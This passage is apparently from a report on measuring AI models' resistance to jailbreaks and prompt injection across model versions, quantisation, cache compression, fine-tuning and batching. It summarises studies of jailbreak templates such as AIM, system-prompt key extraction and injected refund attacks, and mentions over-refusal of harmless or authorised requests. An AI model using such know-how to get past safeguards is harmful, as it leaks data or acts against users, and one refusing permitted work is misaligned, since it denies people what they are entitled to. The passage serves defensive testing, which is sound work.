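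*What Victims Take Away* (2026) follows live defences after a prompt injection has breached them. Where the defenders deployed no change, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time. Because the attackers chose what to send and when, this rate does not measure drift. Of the changes that defenders made, 91% rewrote the instructions and 7% switched the model.

The study's comparison group would still be useful in a drift experiment. For breaches with later attacks both before and after the defender's first change, the success rate against that defender fell from 54% to 24%. Over the same intervals, the success rate of the same families of attack against other defenders went from 30% to 28%, so a general weakening of the attacks explains little of the fall. A team looking for provider drift could make a similar comparison by running a second copy of its whole application on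 a model it hosts itself and never updates.

Such a team would also need to send legitimate requests in every round. In one of Leong's message layouts, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had properly authorised, so its 0% attack success rate in that layout is not evidence that it could spot attacks. With another layout, it carried out 26 of the 50. The shop would need to check that the assistant still issues legitimate refunds. If an update makes the model reluctant to use the refund tool at all, the security score will rise even though the assistant can no longer be relied on to give refunds.

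The number of tries per attack also has to stay the same. More tries give the attacker more chances to succeed, and they give the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these false alarms accumulate when one successful try is enough to count the attack as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tries is about 64%. A team that increased the number of tries between March and September could therefore record a large drop in robustness even if no attack had worked.

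Finally, each round should run over several days, because backends differ. The team could send the full attack set once a day for a week in March and again in September, and save the fingerprint with each reply where the provider supplies one. If the daily scores ranged from 92 to 96 in March and from 84 to 88 in September, routing on a single day could not explain the fall. If both weeks ranged from 84 to 96, a single test in each month could have shown a 12-point drop, a 12-point rise or no change.

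## The same attacks on successive model versions

Providers often serve several named versions of a model at once, so a tester can send the same attacks to each and compare the scores. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain and the judge stayed the same, the change of version caused the difference. The test can't show which part of the change was responsible, because a new version may combine new weights with new filters and a new hidden system prompt. The shop faces such a change whenever the provider points the shop's alias to a new version or retires its snapshot.

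### GPT snapshots from 2023 and 2024

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 100 sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21% of them, and the June version answered 5%. The researchers then put the same questions inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4's answer rate under this attack fell from 78% in the March version to 31% in the June version.

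GPT-3.5 barely changed. It answered 2% of the plain questions in March and 8% in June, and its answer rate under AIM fell from 100% to 96%. Chance could plausibly explain that drop, because only four questions switched (p ≈ 0.13).

GPT-4's fall of 47 points is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a single jailbreak template, AIM. AIM had more votes than any other jailbreak on a public website that collected them, so OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse it specifically. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen et al., 2024) and *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) later found that old jailbreaks became less effective on newer versions while freshly generated ones kept working, which fits that explanation. A team that reuses its March attacks in September can compare the two versions more directly, but if those attacks have become public, the newer version's score may overstate its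 robustness.

Chen and colleagues also reported large declines on ordinary tasks, some of which reflect changed behaviour more than lost ability. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed. On a test of identifying prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version called almost every number composite, which was correct for the half that were not prime.

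This objection matters less for security, where an attack's success depends on what the model does. But a change in style can still cause scoring errors. GPT-4's average reply to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because its refusals went from a paragraph of explanation to one short sentence. A judge that searches for set phrases could miscount after such a change.

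*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested more versions: three snapshots of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4 and three of GPT-4o, along with several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. It used three automated methods of writing jailbreaks. GPTfuzz makes random changes to templates written by people, while PAIR and TAP use an attacking model to rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies. The methods stayed the same across versions, but the wording of the prompts could change, which makes it harder for a provider to do well by training against known prompts. GPT-4 judged the replies.

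The newest version was often not the most resistant. Among the GPT-3.5 snapshots, the one from November 2023 refused the most jailbreaks, and the one from January 2024 refused fewer. The January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 did best against all three attack methods, but the next one, from April, did worst of the four against GPTfuzz. GPT-4o mostly improved with each release. In the Qwen family, the newest 7-billion-parameter model was more resistant than its predecessors, but the newest 32-billion-parameter model was less resistant.

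The study's performance drop rate needs careful interpretation. It divides the fall in refusals under attack by the refusal rate without an attack. Suppose an old version refuses 50% of harmful requests without an attack and 40% under attack, while a new version refuses 100% and 60%. The drop rate doubles from 20% to 40%, although attacks on the new version succeed less often. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in the smallest Qwen models and rightly gave more weight to the refusal rates themselves.

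The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 had a good jailbreak score but labelled the sentiment of film reviews correctly only 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two snapshots. It also often ignored the required answer format. The researchers suspected a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and doing ordinary work. When they trained a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples, it resisted all three jailbreak methods better but did worse on three of five classification datasets. The experiment used one small model and one training set, so it shows that such a trade-off can occur but doesn't establish what happened at OpenAI.

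Liu and colleagues also sent classification questions, some with misleading wording, to the undated alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` every week from late January 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the alias from its June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. Between 12 and 19 February, accuracy on ordinary wording fell on three of the five datasets and rose on one. GPT-4's results hardly changed over the same weeks.

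### A later snapshot that kept secrets less well

In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues used a test with a much simpler judge. They put a secret key in the model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the reply. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, spread evenly over 16 kinds of attack.

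| Model | Snapshot | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023 | 4.63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.56% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 1.81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | January 2024 | 2.13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.01% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.10% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.20% |

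The GPT-3.5 gap is about eight standard errors if the attempts are independent, and it would remain clear even if similarities among the attacks tripled the variance. On the shop's scale, moving from the November snapshot to the January one would have lowered the score from 95.4 to 83.9. Liu and colleagues also found the January snapshot less resistant, using different attacks and a different judge, which makes this pair the best-supported example of a later snapshot with weaker resistance.

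The other differences, which Evertz and colleagues call notable, are much less certain. Chance could easily produce the gaps within GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The early improvement in GPT-4o would be unusual by chance (p ≈ 0.01), but it rests on very few events, roughly ten successes against one.

For models with public weights, the researchers also varied quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 32.3% of the time with 2-bit weights, 10.0% with 8-bit weights and 21.2% with the original weights. Attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time on one packaged copy of CodeLlama 7B and 58.2% on another, though both used 4-bit weights. Even an exact model name and bit count may therefore not be enough to identify what a tester attacked.

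Security papers often don't identify their models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work. Evertz and colleagues found this problem in 53 of the 72 papers they reviewed from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and none of the 53 discussed it. A robustness figure from one of those papers can't serve as a baseline for comparison with a later model version.

A change of version can also affect the judge. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used three OpenAI models to detect hateful posts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 found 82% of them, a January 2024 version found 41%, and GPT-4.1 found 62%. The later models defined hate more narrowly, so they flagged fewer posts overall and fewer by mistake. If used as judges, they might also count fewer attacks as successful.

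### Two generations of models that read images

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared four models with their successors in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. A team of 26 professional attackers wrote 726 prompts seeking help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same prompts. Every model received every prompt once through its provider's official interface. People who did not know which model had written a reply rated its harmfulness on a five-point scale, producing 82,256 ratings.

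The success rates moved in different directions, depending on the family and the type of prompt:

| Older and newer model | Image and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest rate of the newer models, although its rate had roughly doubled. For the GPT pair, whether the newer model appears more robust depends on the share of prompts with images. The attack success rate rose by 18 points with images and fell by 4 without them, so if a share *w* of the prompts had images, the overall change would be 18*w* − 4(1 − *w*) points, which is negative when *w* is below about 18%. Ford and colleagues, who used images in half their prompts, reported a decline in robustness,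 but a tester with few image prompts would have reported an improvement. A shop whose customers attach photographs of damaged goods needs image attacks in its test set.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the first round. The figures above come from its results table, and the headline changes follow from them. But its text puts the success rates of attacks on GPT-4o at 6.7% with images and 4.3% without. If those rates were right, GPT-5 would be much more vulnerable than GPT-4o to text-only attacks too, so the small text-only improvement is uncertain.

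An even bigger question is what counts as a success. For seven of the eight models, the published overall rate matches the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so a reply that one rater found mildly harmful counts as much as a dangerous one. The paper also publishes the full distribution of ratings, which makes it possible to apply stricter rules:

| Older and newer model | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Very harmful or worse |
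|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o under either stricter rule. Claude's decline shrinks from more than eight points to about one. The two other families improve under every rule.

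A change in how GPT models decline requests probably explains much of this. Raters marked 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings as stock refusals, such as "I can't help with that", but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 usually engaged with the request in a way raters found harmless. A rater could more easily see mild harm in such a reply than in a flat refusal. Raters disagreed most often about the boundary between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, which is also the paper's cutoff. The panel also changed, from 17 people in the first round to 12 in the second. A uniformly harsher panel can't fully explain the change in scores, since two families' ratings improved, but a panel stricter about borderline replies would have counted against GPT-5 more than GPT-4o.

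A cruder judge that counts every response except a stock refusal as a successful attack would have been even less accurate, giving attack success rates of about 37% for GPT-4o and over 99% for GPT-5. A team that kept this judge when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have seen its robustness score fall sharply.

### Small open models on trust benchmarks

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for drift across more releases. On their own machines, they ran three successive generations from each of four model families with public weights (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), for a total of 12 models. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with the prompt worded in three different ways. The benchmarks covered truthfulness, social bias, recognizing toxic text and recognizing requests that a model should refuse.

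Benchmark scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points from one model generation to the next. To estimate how much scores would change by chance, the researchers simulated generations in which the underlying success rate on each benchmark stayed the same. The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points. Of the 40 real changes, 19 (47.5%) were decreases. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, rose from 42.5 to 51.3 and then fell to 24.7.

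Fan and colleagues warn that 2.22 is a reference point, not an exact estimate of noise. It may well be too high, because they reused the same questions and had the software always pick the most likely fragment, so an unchanged model should have given almost the same answers twice. The result also doesn't depend on models getting larger between generations, since the average change was 7.68 points among releases that kept the same size.

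It is unclear how far this applies to security scores, because none of the questions was an attack, all the models were small, and the researchers used non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks. The two benchmarks closest to safety, on toxic text and refusals, were proxies with labels derived from simple rules. Scores on those two moved by about 6.4 points on average, and seven of the 16 changes were downward. The study is good evidence that a score applies only to the release tested and that the next release may well do worse, but the shop can't use it to predict how many points its own score will move.

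### Providers' own comparisons

Providers sometimes publish version comparisons in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat compared the cards from spring 2026 and found that each company had measured prompt injection differently. OpenAI tested known injections delivered through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, on a scale where higher is better.

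If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly 18 times as high. A score that rounds to 0.998 requires at least 400 attempts if each one counts equally as a pass or a fail. With 400 attempts per model, the scores would mean one successful attack against the older model and 15 against the newer one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests if the attempts were independent. However, the attacks may have been variants of a few templates, in which case the drop in score could come from one or two weaknesses.

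The drop is notable because these were known attacks, which a provider can train against. Of the results in these cards, this one matters most to the shop because its assistant reads email from strangers. A customer's application could have become less resistant to injections already in OpenAI's test set when the customer switched from the older model to the newer one.

Anthropic tested with attackers that changed their approach in response to the model. On coding tasks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time before additional safeguards. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks on coding tasks less well than Opus 4.7, but the article doesn't give the figure for Opus 4.7.

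In a browser, the trend was the opposite. Professional testers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, again without the additional safeguards. They succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Sonnet and Opus are separate product lines, so part of this difference may reflect the product line rather than the model's age. Still, two companies choosing Opus 4.8, one for a coding assistant and the other for a browser assistant, could draw opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic's models were becoming more secure.

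### Evidence that newer models resist better

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tried 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. Success rates generally fell in newer models, most clearly among models of the same family. With 60 questions, the rate for a single method and model has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points either way, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison.

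Their judge first removes material unrelated to the original question from a reply, then counts a success only if what remains is a complete answer. The full version of the judge agreed with human labels on 97.3% of 330 replies, and the cheaper version used for the comparison agreed on 95.2%. On the same replies, the judge from *JailbreakRadar* caught nearly every real success, but only 24% of the replies it flagged were successes. It tended to accept any agreeable reply, even one that did not contain what the attacker had asked for.

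A judge that counts every reply except a refusal as a successful attack can make an improved model look less robust. Suppose an old version refuses outright in 90 of 100 attacks and gives real help in ten. Its successor refuses 60, gives real help in five and responds to the other 35 with general safety advice. The attack success rate falls from 10% to 5% if the judge counts only real help, but rises from 10% to 40% if it counts everything except refusals.

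This partly reconciles the findings of Huang and colleagues with those of Ford and colleagues. Both sets of data suggest that newer GPT models give less help that is seriously harmful, and GPT-5 appears to decline only when mild harm is counted. Claude's decline, however, remains under the stricter rules. Huang and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so a general trend in two other model families is compatible with a regression in Claude.

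The conflict over Llama is also smaller than it first appears. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of the smallest Llama 3 model, which Meta had not tuned for conversation, resisted two of the three jailbreak methods worse than any of its predecessors. Among the versions tuned to follow instructions, which a company would normally use for a customer-service assistant, Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 against PAIR and TAP and worse only against GPTfuzz.

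The January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 is a clear exception, because two studies with different methods found it weaker than its predecessor. The decline in GPT-5.5's score on known injections is another. If that test checks for a harmful action, the way a judge treats polite refusals does not explain the decline. On balance, a newer GPT or Llama model is more likely than not to resist a typical jailbreak better than an older one. That tendency is too weak to justify a customer skipping the retest, particularly for prompt injection, which most of these jailbreak studies did not cover.

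### New successes behind a better average

Even a real improvement can bring new weaknesses. Suppose 30 of the shop's 200 attacks succeed on the old version, for a score of 85, and 12 succeed on the new one, for a score of 94. Five attacks succeed on both versions, 25 only on the old one and seven only on the new one. The improvement is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002 when comparing the same attacks), but more than half of the attacks that succeed on the new version had failed on the old one.

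An attacker needs only one of those seven attacks. If that attack triggers unauthorised refunds, and the 25 that stopped working only made the assistant use forbidden phrases, the shop may be worse off despite the higher score. Its other protections may not help, because the team will have built them around the old version's weaknesses. A refund limit set after an earlier incident would still apply, but a filter written to catch last spring's wording might miss the new attack.

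Chen and colleagues found this kind of turnover on ordinary questions. GPT-4's June version solved slightly more visual puzzles than the March version but failed some that the March version had solved. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, although 27.9% of its answers changed. Up to 14% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, with nearly as many going from wrong to right. Some of these changes were random. When the researchers asked each GPT-3.5 version the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers changed, compared with 27% between versions.

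Huang and colleagues observed that small models sometimes withstand complicated jailbreaks because they can't follow the instructions and so produce irrelevant output. A more capable successor might understand the same prompt and comply. The shop's old model might fail to complete an injected task that requires it to decode a message, look up an order and then issue a refund, because it loses track halfway. The new model could refuse more attacks overall and still carry out that one.

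A new model version may also lack protections that the previous one had. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, that defences trained into one model's weights don't automatically transfer to the next, so each new model needs its own round of training. If a provider trained the old version to resist a particular trick but left the relevant examples out of the next round, the weakness could return even as general resistance improved. Xu and colleagues also warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and so need different defences. The overall score can therefore stay the same even when one weakness has replaced another.

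A team can look for new weaknesses by listing every attack that failed on the old version and succeeded on the new one. It should then repeat each one, say 20 times on both versions, because an attack that works half the time on both will often appear on the list by chance. If an attack succeeds in none of 20 tries on the old version and 12 of 20 on the new one, the weakness is almost certainly new, whatever happened to the average success rate.

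The repeat runs need the old version, so the team has to do them before the provider shuts it down.

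## Experiments that alter the weights or the serving system

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can change its weights or serving software while keeping everything else fixed. Customers comparing hosted versions can't. Most of these experiments use small models with public weights and count refusals of openly harmful requests, so the figures don't transfer directly to an assistant that reads email. They still suggest which changes could lower a score from 93 to the mid-70s and which almost certainly could not.

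### How a small numerical shift reverses a refusal

Before writing each fragment of a reply, a model gives every possible fragment a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an email asks the shop's assistant for another customer's address, and only two openings are likely. "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, scores 2.10, and "Sure", which leads to the address, scores 2.05. At temperature 0 the software picks the higher score, so the assistant refuses. If a change in the weights or the arithmetic raises the score for "Sure" by 0.06, to 2.11, the assistant opens with "Sure" instead. The model scores each later fragment based on the text so far, which now begins with agreement, so it will probably go on to give the address.

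At temperature 1, this shift would raise the probability of "Sure" from 1/(1 + e^0.05), or 48.8%, to 50.2%, increasing the attack's chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points. At temperature 0, the same shift takes the attack from never working to always working. Testers often choose temperature 0 to remove sampling noise, but it makes the result of a borderline attack more sensitive to tiny numerical changes.

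How far the score moves depends on how many attacks are close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Of the shop's 200 attacks, 190 fail. Suppose the margin between refusing and complying is under 0.06 for four of those 190 and under 1 for 50 of them. A shift of 0.06 towards compliance on every attack would lower the shop's score by 2 points, and a shift of 1 would lower it by 25.

The effect of a change on the score depends as much on the direction in which it shifts individual attacks as on the size of those shifts. Rounding errors make some attacks more likely to succeed and others less likely, so their effects on the score largely cancel, but the losses add up when a change weakens refusals in general.

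*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this sensitivity by adding random noise to Llama 3 8B. Without noise, 10.7% of harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded. Three increasing levels of noise in the weights raised this to 14.7%, 15.7% and 16.7%. Noise in the activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates from a request, had more effect, raising the rate to 14.2%, 20.3% and 25.7% before it fell to 23.3% at the highest level.

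The researchers suggest that safety training leaves a sharp boundary that small disturbances can cross. But noise also damages the model in other ways. At the highest level of activation noise, its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell from 68% to 52%. As the damage increased, the measured attack success rate also depended more on the choice of judge. For the undamaged model, the rates from three judges ranged from 8% to 13%. For the noisiest one, the rate was 23.3% with the HarmBench judge, 56.0% with a search for refusal phrases, and 62.7% with the safety model Llama Guard 3.

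### Training for another purpose

A provider may train a model further for reasons unrelated to security, such as improving its medical answers. Kaplan tested how such training affects behaviour in other areas by training Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan varied only the share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all, and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The training left the original weights unchanged and fitted a small set of added weights, about 42 million for the Llama model, or 0.5% of its size.

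Kaplan then asked the trained models the same questions about resources and influence as in the null test. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and the operator can switch this off. The table shows the change in its rate of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
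|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

None of the questions in this test concerned medicine, so the narrow training had changed the model's behaviour well outside the subject of that training. When Kaplan instead put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt of the Qwen model that had not received this training, its answers to these questions did not change.

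Providers are unlikely to knowingly train on thousands of harmful medical answers, so the models trained only on correct advice are a closer match for a routine update. These models changed too. After the training, the share of HarmBench requests refused fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. These figures are rough because the set has only 35 requests. Kaplan's stated precision implies 95% intervals of about 5 to 33 points for Llama and 15 to 47 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned this comparison in advance and calls it exploratory. With reasoning on, Qwen's refusal rate fell by 9 points, which chance could explain.

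A plausible reason for the fall in refusals is that all 6,000 training examples paired a question with a helpful answer, so the models saw no examples of refusing. The same training did not detectably worsen the answers about resources and influence. Averaging both kinds of question into one score would have diluted the fall in refusals, and might have hidden it.

The reasoning column is also relevant to the serving system, because the provider or the customer can change that setting without changing the weights. The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked normal with reasoning on and was 30 points worse with it off. In a separate run, as few as 256 fragments of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, shrank the gap from 21 points to 5. Even the untrained Qwen model gave acceptable answers 95.6% of the time with reasoning and 82.8% without. If a provider shortened its default reasoning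 to save money, customers who had never set it themselves could score lower on a test like this one.

Work on how models produce refusals suggests why unrelated training might disturb them. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three models that had completed only the first stage of training, on general text. These models already refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in one collection. The paper identified fewer than 1% of each model's neurons, its basic computing units, as a "refusal circuit". The circuit alone refused every request in the collection, and the model refused none with the circuit switched off. Switching it off in Llama 3 8B raised the success rate of HarmBench requests from 48% to 91%, far more than switching off the same number of random neurons did.

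If refusals depend on such a small part of the model, a later round of training could damage it by accident. Yu and colleagues followed the circuit through 20 saved copies of Llama 3 8B during safety training. The overlap between the circuits in successive copies fell from 98% to 78%. But independent searches of the same copy found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons, so a model has several such circuits, and some of the apparent change may come from the search. The training was also meant to change refusals, so the result doesn't show that training on medicine or programming would change the circuit as much.

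In the same study, Yu and colleagues repeated some of their safety training with four different random seeds. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across the four runs was between 2.4 and 7.0 points, depending on the model and method. A provider that retrained a model with the same recipe and data but a different seed could therefore change a customer's score by several points.

Safety training can also raise a robustness score while making the model refuse more harmless requests, which the score doesn't measure. Ordinary safety training cut the success rate of HarmBench requests against Llama 3 8B from 50% to 17%, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 18.8%.

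### Weights with fewer bits

A provider can also change a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Most models have 16 bits per weight after training. Quantisation to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values lie 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory, but every weight has a small error. Together these errors shift the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure".

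*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B with three quantised versions of itself. One used 8 bits, another used plain 4-bit rounding, and the third used AWQ, a method that protects the weights with the most influence on the output. Each version received 300 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and 300 from DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model will go along with deception. A DeepSeek model judged the replies.

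| Version | Complied with unsafe requests | Complied with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% |

Two of the three quantised versions complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, but chance could easily explain all the differences in that column if the samples are treated as independent. The only clear change is the 11-point rise in deception at 4 bits (p ≈ 0.007), and the evidence for it is a little weaker than the p-value implies because it was the largest of six differences.

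The same paper reports a much bigger effect in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, mostly because incoherent replies were counted as compliant. Plain 4-bit rounding raised compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies, which repeat themselves heavily, from 3.1% to 42%. Asked for an insult, for example, the model produced a loop about "insinuating". At most 58% of the rounded model's replies can have been both coherent and compliant, compared with at least 53.6% of the original model's. Coherent compliance therefore rose by no more than 4.4 points, although the published rate rose by 21.

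Liu and colleagues found a clearer loss of robustness in their noise study. Storing the weights of Llama 3 8B in 4 bits raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 10.7% to 21.0%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.5 points. Storing the activations in 4 bits as well raised the success rate to 25.7%. Evertz and colleagues had found that an 8-bit copy of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was better than the original at keeping secret keys confidential.

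Conflicting results are common in the literature. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews studies in which moderate quantisation made models harder to jailbreak and heavy quantisation made them easier to jailbreak. One of these studies, by Belkhiter and colleagues (2024), found that quantised models were better at resisting attacks transferred from another model but more vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them. That would make sense if transferred attacks depend on the exact weights of the model they were written for. A team that reruns stored attacks might then see its robustness score rise after a provider quantises the model, even though new attacks written for the quantised model would be more likely to succeed.

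Al Hakim and colleagues found in experiments on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that quantisation weakened safety, more so in Korean and Arabic than in English. Methods that recalculate the rounding scale for each request did less harm than methods that fix it in advance. A shop that has Korean customers but tests only in English could miss most of the effect.

### A compressed memory of the conversation

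Quantisation can affect a model even when its weights don't change. For each fragment of text it reads, a model calculates two lists of numbers per layer, a key and a value. It uses them again to write each new fragment, so the server keeps them in memory as the key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests in progress. Storing it with fewer bits lets the provider serve more customers per chip, and the provider can do this even if it has promised to keep the weights fixed.

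*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) counts the requests that each of 11 models refused at full precision but answered after its cache was compressed. No single number of bits was safe for every model. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

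The Qwen figure overstates the practical danger. Engineers usually check compression with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and Qwen's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. No provider would knowingly serve a model in that state. Mistral is more worrying because it lost almost a sixth of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so an engineer who checked only perplexity would have approved the change.

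Results from real serving software are more useful than either. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, offers operators two 8-bit cache formats. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one and 7.1% with the other. The first format uses more of its eight bits for the range of values and fewer for precision. With a simulated cache of evenly spaced 8-bit values, the same model lost only 0.2%, so the number of bits alone is a poor predictor of the effect.

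If all 190 of the shop's failed attacks failed because the model refused, losing 7.1% of those refusals would let about 13 more attacks through and lower the score from 95 to about 88. Losing 30.3% would lower it to about 66. Xu and colleagues counted lost refusals but not new ones, so the score would fall less if some attacks that had worked stopped working at the same time.

The researchers also worked out why models differ so much. With *b* bits, the values a cache can store lie

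R / (2ᵇ − 1)

apart, where R is the range they have to cover. In the simplest scheme, one range serves a whole layer. If the most extreme channel (one position in the lists) spans 60 units, then at 4 bits the steps are 4 units wide. A channel that only varies between −1 and 1 rounds to zero everywhere, and whatever it carried disappears. A model whose refusals depend on such quiet channels will lose them, while its general ability to predict text may survive.

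Two further experiments support this account. Keeping the first two of Qwen's 28 layers at full precision cut its lost refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. Giving each group of 64 channels its own range cut Gemma's lost refusals at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. But neither remedy worked for every model.

The replies also fit the example of "Sorry" and "Sure", at least for Qwen, whose replies after compression always differed from the originals at the first fragment. Mistral's replies first differed anywhere in the first 31 fragments, so some of its refusals must have begun normally and gone wrong later.

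### Requests that share a chip

Servers save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. Batching can change a customer's answer because computers round after each addition. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A chip adds up thousands of products for every score it calculates, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the model at that moment can therefore shift the scores slightly.

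*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of this effect, all at temperature 0. The first gave three small models the same prompts in batches of different sizes. Labels changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for tests of knowledge and reasoning, which made refusals look unusually fragile.

That impression did not last once Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions, though the figure is approximate because only one person did the reviewing. The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than others. The rate per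 model ranged from zero to 2.39%. Of the changes in safety labels, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way.

A third study varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could have detected only an effect of 4.7 percentage points or more. It also could not confirm that most of the requests had really shared a batch. Only 31 outcomes changed direction, but 28 of them became less safe, which is a reason to repeat the study with more data.

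The fourth study provides the best evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to change and ran them twice on the same type of chip. With the standard software, 22 labels changed. With batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, no labels changed and the replies were identical word for word. So rounding order caused the changes on this chip and with these models.

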